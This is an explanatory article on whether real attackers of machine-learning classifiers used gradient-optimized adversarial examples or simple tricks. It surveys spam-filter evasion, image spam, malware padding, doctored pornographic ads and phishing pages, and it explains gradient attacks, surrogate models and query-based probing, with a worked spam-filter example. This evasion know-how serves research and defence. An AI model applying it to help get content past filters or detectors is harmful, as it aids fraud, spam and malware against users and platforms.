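# Did real attackers on machine learning systems use optimized adversarial examples or simple evasion tricks?

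## What separates an optimized adversarial example from a simple evasion trick?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how to attack and defend computer systems that learn from data. Its best-known subject is evasion, in which someone alters an input, such as an email, a photograph or a program file, so that a trained system gets it wrong. In *Wild Patterns* (2017), Biggio and Roli trace research on evasion to work on spam filters in 2004. That research grew into a large field after 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes almost invisible to a person could make a deep neural network misclassify an image. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counted more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning from 2021 to July 2024.

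Much of that research concerns inputs that a computer has calculated. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) addresses doubts about whether criminals bother with this calculation. In a talk on the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues explained that the doubts came from industry participants at a seminar in July 2022, some of whom kept saying that "real attackers guess".

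An optimized adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed using a search procedure guided by a model's gradients, or estimates of them, to cause an error. A simple evasion trick, such as a misspelling, a blur, or a block of harmless text under an advertisement, is a change that someone makes from experience or guesswork, without any search over the model's scores. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses "adversarial example" more broadly, for any input that an attacker designs to make a model err. That definition includes deliberate misspellings, as well as jailbreaks, which get a language model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Many other papers use the term only for small, calculated changes, so people who agree about what attackers did can still disagree about whether adversarial examples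 are common in practice.

### Scores, thresholds and gradients

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a malware detector, which sorts program files into benign and malicious. Such a model usually computes a score and compares it with a threshold, and evasion succeeds when the score falls on the wrong side. A spam filter, for example, might send every message that scores above 0 to the junk folder. An image classifier with many classes instead computes a score for each class and picks the highest.

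A gradient is the list of rates at which a model's score changes as each part of the input changes. If brightening one pixel by a tiny amount raises the score for "stop sign" by three times that amount, and brightening its neighbour by the same amount lowers the score by half that amount, the gradient's entries for those two pixels are 3 and −0.5. An attacker with the whole list can tell which way to change each pixel and which pixels affect the score most.

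### The standard optimization problem

Research papers mostly pose the attacker's task in one form. Gilmer and colleagues found the same rules in well over fifty papers on defences, and wrote the problem as follows:

maximize L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ < ε

Here x is the original input, a long list of numbers such as pixel values, and y is its correct label. The attacker adds δ (delta), a list of the same length, to x. L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is. The most common loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. It is about 0.1 if that probability is 90%, and about 4.6 if it is 1%. Training adjusts the model to lower the loss, while the attacker leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the input to raise it.

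The remaining symbols describe the limit on the attacker's change to the input. ‖δ‖ is the norm of the change, a measure of its size, and ε (epsilon) is the cap on that norm. Several norms are in use. The max norm is the largest change to any single number in the input, the L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the old input and the new one, and L0 is the count of numbers that differ. The cap began as a proxy for changes a person would not notice, and critics dispute how well it describes real attackers.

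For a neural network, no formula gives the exact answer, so researchers approximate it. The approximation that needs the least computation is the fast gradient sign method, introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). It computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every number in the input by ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. These small changes can have a large effect because they add up across the input. In a model that multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results, shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the total by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. This increase grows with n even though the cap on each shift stays the same, and a photograph can contain hundreds of thousands of numbers.

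Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε at 0.25 and pixel values from 0 to 1, the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. Random noise of the same size works poorly because the effects of its pixel changes cancel out on average.

A stronger method, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps and moves the input back inside the permitted region after each one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran this search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses for each image were close together. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. If they are right, a model that withstands projected gradient descent should also withstand other gradient attacks, which is why researchers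 rely on it heavily as a test.

### One spam filter, three ways past it

An invented spam filter, far simpler than any in use, can show how much the calculation helps an attacker who has other options. The filter adds 2.0 to a message's score for the word "free" and 3.0 for "pills", and subtracts 1.5 for each "meeting". It ignores all other words, subtracts a constant 2.5 from every message's score, and treats anything above 0 as spam. "Free pills" scores 2.0 + 3.0 − 2.5 = 2.5, so it goes to the junk folder, but three attackers want it delivered.

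| Edit | New score | What the attacker has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Add "meeting" twice | 2.5 − 3.0 = −0.5 | The filter's weights |
| Write "pi11s" for "pills" | 2.5 − 3.0 = −0.5 | That filters dislike the word "pills" |
| Paste in 26 words from a news story, averaging −0.1 each | 2.5 − 2.6 = −0.1 | That news stories rarely look like spam |

All three messages get through. In a linear filter, the gradient of the score is the list of weights. The attacker who adds "meeting" has therefore solved a small version of the optimization problem, because no other word in the example lowers the score as fast, and one copy would have left the score at 1.0. The earliest academic attacks on spam filters worked this way. Biggio and Roli describe them as changing the words with the largest positive or negative weights first, to alter as little of the message as possible.

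The attacker with the news story changed thirteen times as many words but needed no access to the filter. Someone who didn't know that 26 words were enough would probably paste in 200, which takes no more effort. The smallest change is therefore not necessarily the easiest to make, and the standard problem limits the size of δ without accounting for the effort of finding it. In practice, spammers did paste in large amounts of harmless text.

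Misspelling is both small and easy, which makes it look like the best of the three, but too much of it damages the payload, the content or function that has to survive the change. A customer can still read "pi11s", but an advertisement with twenty such spellings is harder to sell from, and a piece of malware with twenty careless edits may not run. The trick also becomes less effective once the filter's owner retrains the filter on recent mail, because "pi11s" then gets its own weight. An adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and changes method in response, then moves on to another spelling.

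The pasted news story works because its words, on the whole, push the filter's score toward honest mail. Words whose weights averaged zero would have achieved nothing, for the same reason that random noise achieves little against an image classifier. The attacker has in effect guessed the sign of the gradient from long experience of what honest mail looks like.

### A scale of effort

An attacker's knowledge of the model can range from that guess to complete knowledge. Researchers place an attacker in this range with a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge, permitted actions and costs. The attacker can inspect the model's internals in a white-box attack but sees only its answers in a black-box attack. NIST uses "gray-box" for anything in between, such as knowing a network's design but not its learned weights.

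The simplest kind of evasion is blind manipulation, in which the attacker never consults the target. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of systems that watch network traffic for intruders, treats blind changes as the most practical attacks in that field, because outsiders can't see such a system's gradients or send it test queries. But as Biggio and Roli point out, even a blind attacker knows roughly what the system is for, and has to know which kinds of change could affect what it measures. For example, adding code that never executes doesn't help against a malware detector that watches programs as they run.

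Query probing means sending inputs to a deployed system and learning from its answers. A person can do this by hand, resubmitting an image with a little more blur each time until the system accepts it. The attacker learns much less from each attempt when the system returns only a label, such as "spam" or "not spam", rather than a numerical score.

An attacker who gets enough answers from a model can build a surrogate, a substitute for the model they can't inspect. Papernot and colleagues developed a way to do this using only the target's labels. They collected a small set of inputs, such as ten images of each handwritten digit, asked the target to label them, and trained their own network on the labels. They then used that network's gradients to generate new inputs in the directions where its output varied most, had the target label those, retrained, and repeated the process. The surrogate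 had failed to learn from extra inputs chosen at random. Finally, they ran an ordinary white-box attack on the surrogate and sent the results to the target. This last step relies on transfer, which is when an attack built on one model also works against another. Biggio and Roli note that an attacker may also train a surrogate on similar data from elsewhere, without querying the target at all before the attack.

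An attacker can also estimate the target's own gradient from outside. If the system returns a score, the attacker slightly changes one number in the input and divides the change in score by the change in input, which gives an approximate entry of the gradient. Repeating this for every entry takes at least one query each, or 30,000 for a colour image of 100 by 100 pixels. Much research has gone into reducing this number, and NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Some of them need only the predicted label, and search along the boundary where the model's answer changes.

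At the top of the scale, the attacker has the model itself and can compute the gradient directly. This takes very little computation. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) report in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* that the fast method needs one run of backpropagation, the routine that already computes gradients during training. The hard part is getting hold of the model. NIST acknowledges that these white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, and says the main reason to study them is to test systems against the worst case.

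The extreme cases are easy to tell apart, but the ones in between are harder to classify. An attacker with a surrogate computes gradients, but never those of the system under attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes another awkward case, in which an attacker tries random changes, keeps whichever scores best, and starts again from there. Searching over the model's scores this way is more than guesswork, but it uses no gradient and also falls outside the strict definition of an optimized example. The person resubmitting blurred images is doing something similar, slowly and by hand. Any count of "gradient attacks", and any confident yes or no on whether real attackers compute gradients, will depend on how the person answering classifies such cases.

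### Malicious use and demonstration

Attacks also differ in purpose, not only in method. A demonstration is an attack that researchers or testers carry out to show that it works, while malicious use is an attack by someone who seeks gain or harm. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) reserve "real-world" for events that happened to an organization outside academia, against its wishes and because of someone's malicious intent. They found that cases labeled "real-world" often don't meet this definition.

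The surrogate attack shows how a research demonstration can be mistaken for a real attack. Papernot and colleagues called their evaluation "real-world", and services run by MetaMind, Amazon and Google misclassified 84.24%, 96.19% and 88.94% of the altered inputs. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports using 800 queries for the Amazon and Google models. But the researchers had created the target models on their own accounts, and nobody suffered any damage. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) adds that the Google service lets customers train models on their own data and is separate from the ready-made image classifier that Google sells. So "researchers fooled Google" is true, but not in the sense most people would expect. Kurakin and colleagues printed their altered images, photographed them with a phone and found that a large fraction still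 fooled a classifier. Their experiment showed that such changes can survive a camera, but it had no victim and assumed full knowledge of the model.

Official documents also blur the line between real attacks and tests or research. MITRE, an American non-profit organization, maintains ATLAS, a widely used catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) describes new case studies as drawn from "real-world attacks or realistic red teaming exercises", so the catalogue mixes real attacks with tests in which hired or in-house experts play the attacker. NIST's chapter on evasion separates benefit fraudsters who wore masks or wigs from researchers whose attacks on malware detectors "did not result in attacks in the wild". But its introduction includes among "well-known cases" people in glasses whom a system misidentified "in high-security settings". The attack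 of this kind that NIST goes on to describe is a research project with printed eyeglass frames, which someone who read only the introduction would mistake for a real break-in.

Reported cases are hard to sort afterwards. Raff and colleagues list six grounds for doubting a case. Some concern what happened, for example that academics ran the attack on curated data. Others concern whether a sensible criminal would want to run it, for example that an easier route to the same goal exists. The team also left out ATLAS cases in which people had worked by human effort alone, so we can't tell from the remaining eight how often attackers preferred simple methods. One of the eight involved no gradient. Researchers took apart Cylance's antivirus product, found the strings that marked a file as trustworthy, and added them to malicious files. This was a demonstration, but it used a simple method, so demonstrations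 should not all be counted as optimized attacks.

Mixing research demonstrations with real incidents has misled people in both directions. Counting demonstrations as incidents makes gradient attacks look common, because researchers publish hundreds of them and criminals don't publish theirs. But dismissing demonstrations altogether discards evidence of what a determined attacker could do. Biggio and Roli argue that designers should simulate attacks before deploying a system, because waiting for malicious cases leaves them unprotected against attacks nobody has tried yet.

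## What did spammers, malware authors and illicit advertisers do to get past filters?

Email spam has the longest record of people evading trained filters for money. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *Novelty, Trends and Questions*, examined 28 million spam messages that the security company Sophos collected in decoy mailboxes from July 2003 to April 2004. About 80% contained some trick aimed at filters, and about 20% used simple disguises, such as symbols, spaces or accents inserted into words.

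Other tricks made the text a filter processed differ from the text the recipient saw. HTML, the language of web pages, allows an email to contain comments that the mail program doesn't display, so a spammer could put a comment between every two letters of "Viagra". The recipient still saw the word, but a filter that didn't interpret HTML found only separate letters. Spammers also hid text from the recipient. One of Graham-Cumming's examples is an advertisement for Viagra followed by an affectionate note from "Mom" about last night's dinner, with the note in white letters on a white background.

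These tricks worked because most filters, like the invented one in the previous section, gave each word a weight and so had to split the message into words first. Spam researchers Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman explain in *Communications of the ACM* that working out how complicated HTML would look on screen took more computation than mail servers could spare. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), sorted the methods then in use and called them generally simple. Most of them disrupted the splitting into words or disguised the content, and did little to attack the filter's statistical calculations.

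Spammers paid attention to which tricks worked. In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, replaced ordinary letters with their numeric HTML codes. Honest mail hardly ever does this, so filters soon caught it, and by 2004 its share was 0%. Over the same period, the share of spam that broke up words with comments or other tags rose from 7% to 15%. This trick can take many forms, some of them hard to detect. Goodman and colleagues add that spammers could easily open Hotmail accounts and send test messages repeatedly until they understood how to beat the filter. Such query probing for gain is the closest these accounts of spam come to optimization, but they describe no procedure for choosing the next message to try and don't estimate how many spammers did this.

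Many spammers were slower to adapt. Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, ran 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010 through six releases of SpamAssassin, a free filter that scores messages against hundreds of hand-written rules. Most tricks became rarer once a release could detect them. But some, such as putting illegal characters in the subject line, became more common after SpamAssassin began to check for them, and the illegal characters declined only after 2008. For about 40% of the spam from 2010, an older set of rules matched better than the newest one. Guerra and colleagues suggest that some senders relied on old bulk-mailing software or still believed the old tricks worked.

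### Good words in practice and in theory

Spammers also added words to try to make their messages look honest. Opinions at the time on whether this worked followed commercial interest. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) noted that companies selling other kinds of filter said it did, while people behind statistical filters said it didn't. When Graham-Cumming added random words to a short spam message, only 0.04% of the altered copies got through. He then put a web bug in each message, a remote image that loads when someone opens the email, showing the sender that it arrived. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that worked. A mail program that blocks remote images defeats this attack completely.

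Results also depended on the filter. Wittel and Wu made 1,000 versions of one short spam message, each with 100 common English words added. SpamBayes, a popular statistical filter, accepted 943 of them as good mail, while another filter, CRM114, let none through. Graham-Cumming reports the criticism that the test messages had very little header information, which most such filters use heavily.

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek described adding good words to spam as one of the most common techniques spammers used. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or honest. The first was a naive Bayes filter, which sets each word's weight by comparing how often the word appears in spam and in honest mail. The second was a maximum entropy filter, which adjusts all the weights together to fit the labels. For each way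 of choosing good words, Lowd and Meek calculated how many a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

| How the spammer picks words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy | Test messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | Never enough | Never enough | None |
| Common in ordinary English (best list) | 898 | 845 | None |
| Common in ordinary English, rare in spam (best list) | 112 | 149 | None |
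| The first good words that testing finds | 59 | 20 | 3,083 and 4,262 |
| The best good words that testing finds | 29 | 9 | 61,982 and 68,987 |

Adding random dictionary words to spam backfired, because so many spammers already did it that the average dictionary word had become a mild sign of spam. Words chosen only for being common helped, but it took more than 800 of them to disguise a typical message. Words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked far better. A spammer can find them with only some public text and a collection of spam, by comparing how often each word appears in the two. A naive Bayes filter makes a very similar comparison when it sets its weights. Those weights are the filter's gradient, so the spammer approximates the gradient by counting words, without access to the filter.

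The methods that use test messages are a real search, and they require only the filter's decision to accept or block each message. The spammer starts with one message that the filter accepts and one that it blocks, and changes the first into the second a word at a time until the filter's decision flips. This produces a message that is only just blocked. The spammer then adds each dictionary word to it in turn, and any word that gets the message accepted is a good one. To find the strongest good words, the spammer also adds known bad words and checks which good words can outweigh them.

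Research on these attacks had gone further than spammers' practice. Lowd and Meek acknowledged that spammers' current good-word attacks might be less sophisticated than theirs. Wittel and Wu thought that strong statistical attacks had limited practical value for spammers, who faced many different filters and didn't know how their targets had set them up. The number of test messages worth sending also depends on how much spam the attack could get through. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test messages reasonable if the resulting word list got 10 million emails through, but thought even 10,000 might be too many against a filter protecting 1,000 accounts.

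Good words also lose their effect when filters are retrained. Lowd and Meek used words found by testing to cut the amount of spam that the filters blocked by between 63% and almost 100%. After they retrained the filters on examples of the attack, both blocked about as much spam as they had before it. This preliminary experiment covered a single scenario and assumed that the filter's owner could retrain faster than spammers could find new words.

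### Advertisements as pictures

Some spammers put their advertisements in images, where text filters could not read them. The trick was in use by 2003 but became a serious problem only in 2006. IronPort, a company that sold spam filters, estimated that image spam made up about 1% of all spam in June 2005. Reports of its figures for the summer of 2006 vary, giving more than 12% (Out-Law, *Spam volumes rocket as images bypass filters says security firm*), 16% (Graham-Cumming, 2006, *The rise and rise of image-based spam*) and 21% (*Image spam grows to 20 percent of spam*, 2006). IronPort also said that 78% of these messages got past older filters, but it had a commercial interest in that claim because it sold a newer filter.

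Spammers changed their image spam in response to each new defence. At first they linked to images stored on the web, and when mail programs began to block those, they attached the images instead. Filters then compared the hash of each attachment with the hashes of known spam images. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and identical files have the same hash. Spammers added random pixels so that every copy had a different one. When some filter makers began using software that reads text in images, spammers drew random lines across the words or cut the image into pieces that the recipient's mail program reassembled.

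By August 2006 spammers were sending animations. In one kind, frames of pure noise lasted a fraction of a second while the frame with the advertisement stayed up for minutes, so a filter could find the real message by picking the frame displayed longest. In a later kind, spammers scattered the pixels of the advertisement over two transparent frames so that neither could be read on its own. SpamAssassin's volunteers soon wrote software that merged the frames and read the result.

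The noise in these pictures looks a little like the δ of the optimization problem, but spammers didn't need to optimize it, because any random change is enough to break an exact match. According to IronPort, they used software that varied the size, colours, background and fonts of each image. They also had to keep the payload readable. Some tried typefaces that text-reading software couldn't handle, but people could hardly read them either, and Graham-Cumming assumes that this is why the tactic died out.

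Disguising spam can also make it easier to detect. By late 2006, filter makers were catching image spam partly by its odd colour palettes, its compression and whether it was animated. Two years earlier, Graham-Cumming had seen that the share of spam containing no tricks was rising, and he thought some spammers had realized that tricks in the text made their messages easier to spot.

### News stories inside malware

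In early 2020, criminals added text from news stories to malware to evade detection. *Trickbot, Emotet Use Text About Trump to Evade Detection* (Trend Micro, 2020) describes examples from TrickBot and Emotet, two malicious programs that began as tools for stealing banking details. One TrickBot file had snippets of a story in The Independent about President Trump's impeachment in the fields for its internal name, description and original file name. Another file had text from CNN in its metadata tags. Trend Micro's own researchers found Emotet files with text from an article about a Trump interview. By March, the criminals had switched to news about the coronavirus.

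None of this text affects what the program does. Vitali Kremez, the head of the security research group SentinelLabs, suggested that the padding was meant to fool machine learning. He reasoned that harmless strings could mislead detectors that examine a file without running it, because such detectors weigh the file's contents much as a spam filter weighs words. He cited the researchers' attack on Cylance's antivirus product as a precedent.

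His inference about the aim is plausible, but no one confirmed that the padding worked. In March 2020, TechRadar quoted Kremez as saying only that the technique "might allow bypasses" of some products. TechRadar added that nobody yet knew whether the strings helped the criminals, and SC Magazine's *Coronavirus news being used to sneak malware past AV programs* likewise described the tactic's overall effectiveness as unknown. The padding also has an older explanation, which applies whether or not the security software uses machine learning. Criminals usually disguise malware with a program called a crypter before sending it, and BleepingComputer, a security news site, reported that crypter makers commonly add text from books or news articles in the hope that security software will treat it as a sign of a safe file.

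The reports mention no sign of optimization. The text followed the headlines, from impeachment to coronavirus, as one would expect if the attackers copied it from news sites that week. Attackers who had tested strings against a detector would have had little reason to prefer current news.

### Doctored images on Chinese social media

The most thorough study of malicious evasion in this period is *Stealthy Porn* (2019), which examined pornographic advertisements. In 2018, Yuan, Tang and colleagues collected about 4.04 million images from Baidu Tieba, a huge group of Chinese discussion forums, and Sina Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, both of which forbid explicit content. They looked for explicit pictures that advertisers had altered to get past automatic checks. Most of these promoted pornographic videos, websites and apps, and some promoted gambling or drugs.

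To find them, the team built a system called Malèna, which relies on advertisers having to show customers how to get in touch and keep enough explicit content visible to attract them. Malèna first works out each file's true format and splits animations into frames. It then drops any picture that has neither text nor a QR code. Next, a neural network finds the people in the picture and traces their outlines, and a second network judges each person separately, so that noise elsewhere in the picture has less influence. Finally, Malèna submits the picture to four existing detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and keeps it only if at least one misses it.

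The team tested Malèna on 500 images they had labelled by hand, half of them doctored advertisements. It detected 212 of the 250 advertisements and wrongly flagged 21 other images. Most of the 38 advertisements it missed had text it failed to detect. In the full collection it flagged 4,353 images, and Yuan and colleagues report over 4,000 confirmed cases.

Of these images, 35.6% got past all four detectors. Yahoo's detector caught the most, 39.7%, and Clarifai's the fewest, 28.5%. These figures don't measure how often an advertiser's attempt succeeds, because Malèna had already filtered out every picture that all four detectors caught. Suppose advertisers had posted 10,000 doctored pictures and all four detectors had caught the same 5,647. The remaining 4,353 would match the study's sample, but 15.5% of all the pictures would have evaded every detector, not 35.6%. The collection also leaves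 out pictures that moderators removed before the team could download them, and any that evaded Malèna.

The team sorted the alterations into seven kinds. Many pictures combined more than one kind, and 816 combined at least three, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Alteration | Share of images | Likely reason it works |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 48.9% | Drowns out the edges of shapes |
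| Covering explicit areas, for example with stickers | 34.8% | Hides the most telling features |
| Rotation | 24.9% | Detectors have seen few tilted pictures |
| Blur | 19.0% | Weakens edges |
| Changed colours, such as greyscale | 3.7% | Removes skin tones |
| Added texture, such as a brick wall | 3.0% | Adds misleading edges |
| Semi-transparency over another picture | 1.0% | Lowers contrast |

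A separate experiment gives better evidence that these methods work, because it started from ordinary pornographic images rather than ones that had already evaded a detector. Yuan and colleagues applied five of the alterations, at four settings each, to 250 images and tested the results on Google's and Yahoo's detectors. A little noise was enough to make both detectors less accurate, and more noise added little. Blur and transparency had to be strong to work. Rotating a picture by 45 or 135 degrees helped it evade detection, but rotating it by 90 or 180 degrees hardly did, perhaps because the detectors' training pictures included only right-angle turns. Green pictures were the hardest to detect and red ones the easiest, which suggests that both detectors relied on skin colour. An advertiser could find any of these effects by trying a few filters in a photo editor.

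Yahoo had published its model, so the team could also look inside it. The network's first layer slides small filters over a picture to produce 64 maps, which mainly pick out edges. The team compared each picture's maps before and after each alteration, and the maps of the altered versions were much poorer. This fits the explanation that the tricks deprive the network of the outlines it needs. But the comparison covers only the first layer and doesn't trace how the damage there changes the final score.

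Yuan and colleagues then searched all the images they had found for optimized adversarial examples, which would look clean, with changes almost too small to see, but evade every detector. They found none. To check that Malèna could detect such images, they made 200 of them against Yahoo's model with the Carlini-Wagner attack, a strong gradient-based method that looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. Yahoo's model classified all 200 as harmless, while Malèna caught 196. The team concluded that the criminals probably relied on a fixed set of alterations rather than gradient descent.

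The control makes this the best direct evidence from the period that real attackers weren't computing perturbations. But the study looked only for subtle perturbations, and an advertiser has no reason to keep a change invisible. The team would have counted a visible optimized pattern as noise in its table. It might also have missed an image optimized to beat one platform's filter, because it passed over images that failed against any of the four detectors. So the study makes subtle optimized examples unlikely on these two platforms in 2018, but it is weaker evidence against conspicuous ones.

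The advertisers also seem to have produced many of their images by making simple changes to the same pictures. In the largest campaign, 1,238 of 1,325 images were versions of one picture with different mixtures of noise, blur, covering and colour. Across the whole collection, 3,981 of the 4,353 images shared explicit material with at least one other. One picture appeared on Tieba 4,171 times. The pattern may be partly specific to China, where strict censorship gives advertisers more reason to disguise their pictures. In a smaller check of 80,000 images from Twitter, the team found six such images.

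### Hijacked accounts and private channels

A picture that gets past the image filter still has to come from an account that the platform hasn't banned. Yuan and colleagues traced the images to 3,080 accounts on Tieba and 472 on Weibo. They say in their introduction that 1,676 of these were legitimate accounts that criminals had taken over, but their detailed analysis supports a smaller number. It covers only accounts that were still active, because the team needed to see their profiles, and Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the Tieba accounts by the end of August 2018. The team identified 377 of the 731 remaining accounts on the two sites as hijacked, using signs such as a natural-looking username and subscriptions to several forums, followed by manual checks. In slides for a talk, they give the shares as 51% hijacked and 24% created for advertising. The figure of 377 is better documented,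 but the hijacked share among the banned accounts may have been different.

The hijacked Weibo accounts hadn't published anything of their own for months or years. Criminals used them only to comment under popular posts, where an old account with a normal history would attract little suspicion and the picture would reach the posts' readers. The accounts made for advertising were easier to recognize because they posted more than 30 times a day and some of their posts were meaningless.

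Email spammers used similar tricks to look trustworthy. Many filters keep a list of senders whose mail they always accept, and Goodman and colleagues warn that a spammer could forge an address that often appears on such lists, such as the one Amazon uses for receipts. Spammers also rented hijacked home computers, in one case for $3 a month each, so that their mail came from addresses not yet on any blacklist. Some put links to respectable websites in their messages. Microsoft's Geoff Hulten found no such links in Hotmail's spam in 2003 but found them in 10% of it a year later, according to the Apache wiki's notes on his talk (2004). When Microsoft introduced SenderID, a system for proving that an email really came from the domain it named, spammers at first used it more than honest senders did, by registering new domains and truthfully certifying that their spam came from them.

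The advertisers on Tieba and Weibo also moved their customers elsewhere as soon as they could. Their pictures mostly gave a QR code or an account name on WeChat or QQ, two Chinese messaging apps. The advertisers disguised these contacts too, for example by writing "penguin" for QQ, whose symbol is a penguin. Of the 1,430 QR codes the team found, 595 were too distorted for a standard open-source scanner, but WeChat's scanner could read them. A customer who scanned one with WeChat could continue there, where Tieba's filters didn't apply.

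## What did the phishing pages that confused a commercial detector look like?

The phrase "real attackers don't compute gradients" came out of a seminar held from 10 to 15 July 2022 at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. The seminar's official report, *Security of Machine Learning* (Biggio, Carlini and colleagues, 2022), lists the week's questions, starting with which attacks are most likely to appear in practice. Kathrin Grosse, a researcher at the University of Cagliari, opened the seminar with a survey of practitioners, who generally responded to the idea of defending their models with "Why do so?" The remark from industry that real attackers guess kept coming up in the discussions that followed. A working group that included Giovanni Apruzzese of the University of Liechtenstein complained that researchers mostly test attacks on standard datasets far removed from deployed systems,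 and it called for closer cooperation with companies.

A week later, on 22 July, Apruzzese and another participant, Fabio Pierazzi of King's College London, were on a call when the remark led them to ask whether real attackers compute gradients. They studied the question with Hyrum Anderson of the security company Robust Intelligence, Savino Dambra and Kevin Roundy of Norton's research group, and David Freeman of Meta. The six posted their paper in December 2022 and presented it in February 2023.

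The title *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* is stronger than the paper's conclusion, which allows that "perhaps real attackers do compute gradients", though nobody can yet prove it. Apruzzese and colleagues ended their talk with the same answer. Later papers have repeated both the title's claim and the more cautious one. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* attributes the view that attackers don't use gradient-based methods to some researchers. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* more carefully cites a lack of concrete evidence that they do, but it applies this to network intrusion, while the new evidence Apruzzese and colleagues collected from real attackers concerned phishing.

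### From 9,174 pages to 100

Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held over 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. The term "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They found no evidence in these results of an incident involving gradients, so they asked an unnamed security company for data from its phishing detector.

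A phishing page imitates a well-known website, such as a bank's, to get visitors to type in their passwords. The company's detector analyzes the page's appearance. It combines several image classifiers for different tasks, such as recognizing the logo, comparing the page with the genuine one or finding the boxes where visitors type. It then outputs a score for how likely the page is to be phishing. The company automatically blocks or allows pages with clear scores and sends the rest to human analysts, whose verdicts help to improve the detector.

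Phishers never see this score. To find out how the detector treated a page, a phisher would have to subscribe to the company's product, visit the page and wait to see whether the company adds it to a blocklist. Probing the detector this way is slow and reveals only whether the page was blocked.

The team looked at pages imitating the 40 websites that phishers targeted most in July 2022. The detector had processed hundreds of thousands of pages that month and sent 9,174 to the analysts as uncertain. Two of the researchers checked the screenshots for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had 100 candidates, after about 4,600 pages, or half of the uncertain pages.

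The other 4,500 or so pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. A brand might have changed its logo, for example, or the page might have had a changing background like Netflix's. About 2% of the pages the team inspected looked like attempts to beat the detector. If the uninspected half was similar, there were about 200 such pages in the month. Some later papers describe the whole set as more than 9,000 "evasions", which wrongly suggests that phishers designed all of them to get past the detector.

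The two authors then examined the 100 candidates closely and counted the tricks in them.

| What the phisher did | Pages |
|---|---|
| Changed the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped images | 20 |
| Left out the company's name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |
| Layered or repeated login forms or images | 10 |
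| Added a pattern to the background | 8 |
| Disguised words related to logging in, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
| Covered part of the page | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several tricks. Six pages had neither a logo nor a company name. The most common tricks interfere with software that reads text in images. Image spammers did the same in 2006, and Apruzzese and colleagues note that phishers have used such methods for decades. The doctored advertisements on Tieba and Weibo also often used blurring and covering.

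The team concluded that the attackers probably didn't use gradient computations to make these changes, but didn't claim certainty, partly because only the attackers could confirm how they made a page. The sample also leaves out any page the detector confidently passed as harmless, and two people looking at screenshots could miss a subtle perturbation.

These pages date from July 2022, seven months after the period that most of the other evidence covers. They are still relevant because they show phishers using old tricks against a new kind of detector. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) explains that security companies had only recently begun to deploy detectors that compare a page's appearance with that of known brands. Earlier data on how phishers fared against such detectors are therefore scarce. If phishers had been using optimized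 adversarial examples against image classifiers before 2022, they would have had little reason to stop by that summer.

### Are people deceived?

A phisher who gets past the detector still needs a visitor to type in a password, and a blurred or missing logo can make the page look less like the real site. Draganovic and colleagues tested whether people notice such flaws. A large security company gave them hundreds of screenshots, taken in late 2022, of phishing pages that had received middling scores from its detector. They chose 18 and mixed in two genuine pages, from Airbnb and Zalando.

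The 126 volunteers, mostly from German-speaking countries, thought they were taking a survey about how people perceive websites. For each screenshot, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that it showed a popular brand's webpage. The fake pages had an average rating of about 4, and the first five averaged about 4.5. People who knew a brand were slightly easier to deceive than people who didn't. Those with a strong interest in IT were as trusting as the other volunteers on the first four fakes, but more sceptical over the last ten.

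These ratings probably overstate how convincing a typical evasive page is. Most of the pages the company supplied were poorly made, but the researchers judged six of the 18 they used hard to recognize as fakes and seven moderately hard. They also showed the most convincing pages first, to avoid raising suspicion early. Someone can also agree that a screenshot shows a Netflix page but be unwilling to enter a password there.

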